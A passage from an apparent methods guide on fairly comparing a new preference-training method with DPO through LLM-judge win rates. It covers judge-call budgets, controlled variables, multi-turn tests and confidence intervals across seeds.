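4. It trains each chosen version twice more with new random seeds, which gives three models per method.
5. It compares the new method with DPO, and each of them with the starting checkpoint. The judge sees every pair of answers in both orders.
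6. It repeats the main comparison at the shared temperature, and again with a second judge.

Step 5 takes 14,490 judge calls (805 prompts × 3 pairs × 3 seeds × 2 orders), and step 6 adds 9,660. Training takes longer. Gupta and colleagues needed about 2.3 hours per run on eight A100 processors, so the 28 runs would take about 64 hours on the same hardware.

| | Keep the same | Vary on purpose | Report |
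|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | DPO's new answers for the main comparison, the checkpoint's for the other two | An outside reference, if readers need a link to published scores | The model version, settings and average length behind each set of answers |
| System prompt | The text, or its absence, and the chat template | One other realistic system prompt | A full example of the text the model receives |
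| Date | One fixed date for every model | A few other dates, chosen in advance, if the result is close | Every date and the win rate for each |
| History | None in the main test | A multi-turn test with a fixed history, then with self-generated histories | Separate scores, with the author of each earlier reply |
| Decoding | Software, length limit, stop rules and one answer per prompt | The shared temperature and each method's own | Both results, and how many temperatures the team tried |
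| Judge | Version, instructions and both answer orders | A judge from another model family | Raw and length-controlled win rates from each judge, and the verdict on every prompt |

The multi-turn test matters if the team wants to recommend its method for chatbots. In Graf and colleagues' experiments with Olmo 3, one training recipe beat another on single-turn prompts but lost to it in conversations.

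If the new method beats DPO only when each uses its own temperature, the team should say that the advantage depends on tuning. If it wins only at the shared temperature, that temperature may not have suited DPO.

A comparison should include the win rate of each of the three training runs as well as the average. If the new method beats DPO 52%, 54% and 56% of the time, the average is 54%, but a 95% interval based on the variation between the three runs is 49% to 59%. That interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of prompts. With eight runs per method and the same spread, it would be 52.3% to 55.7%.
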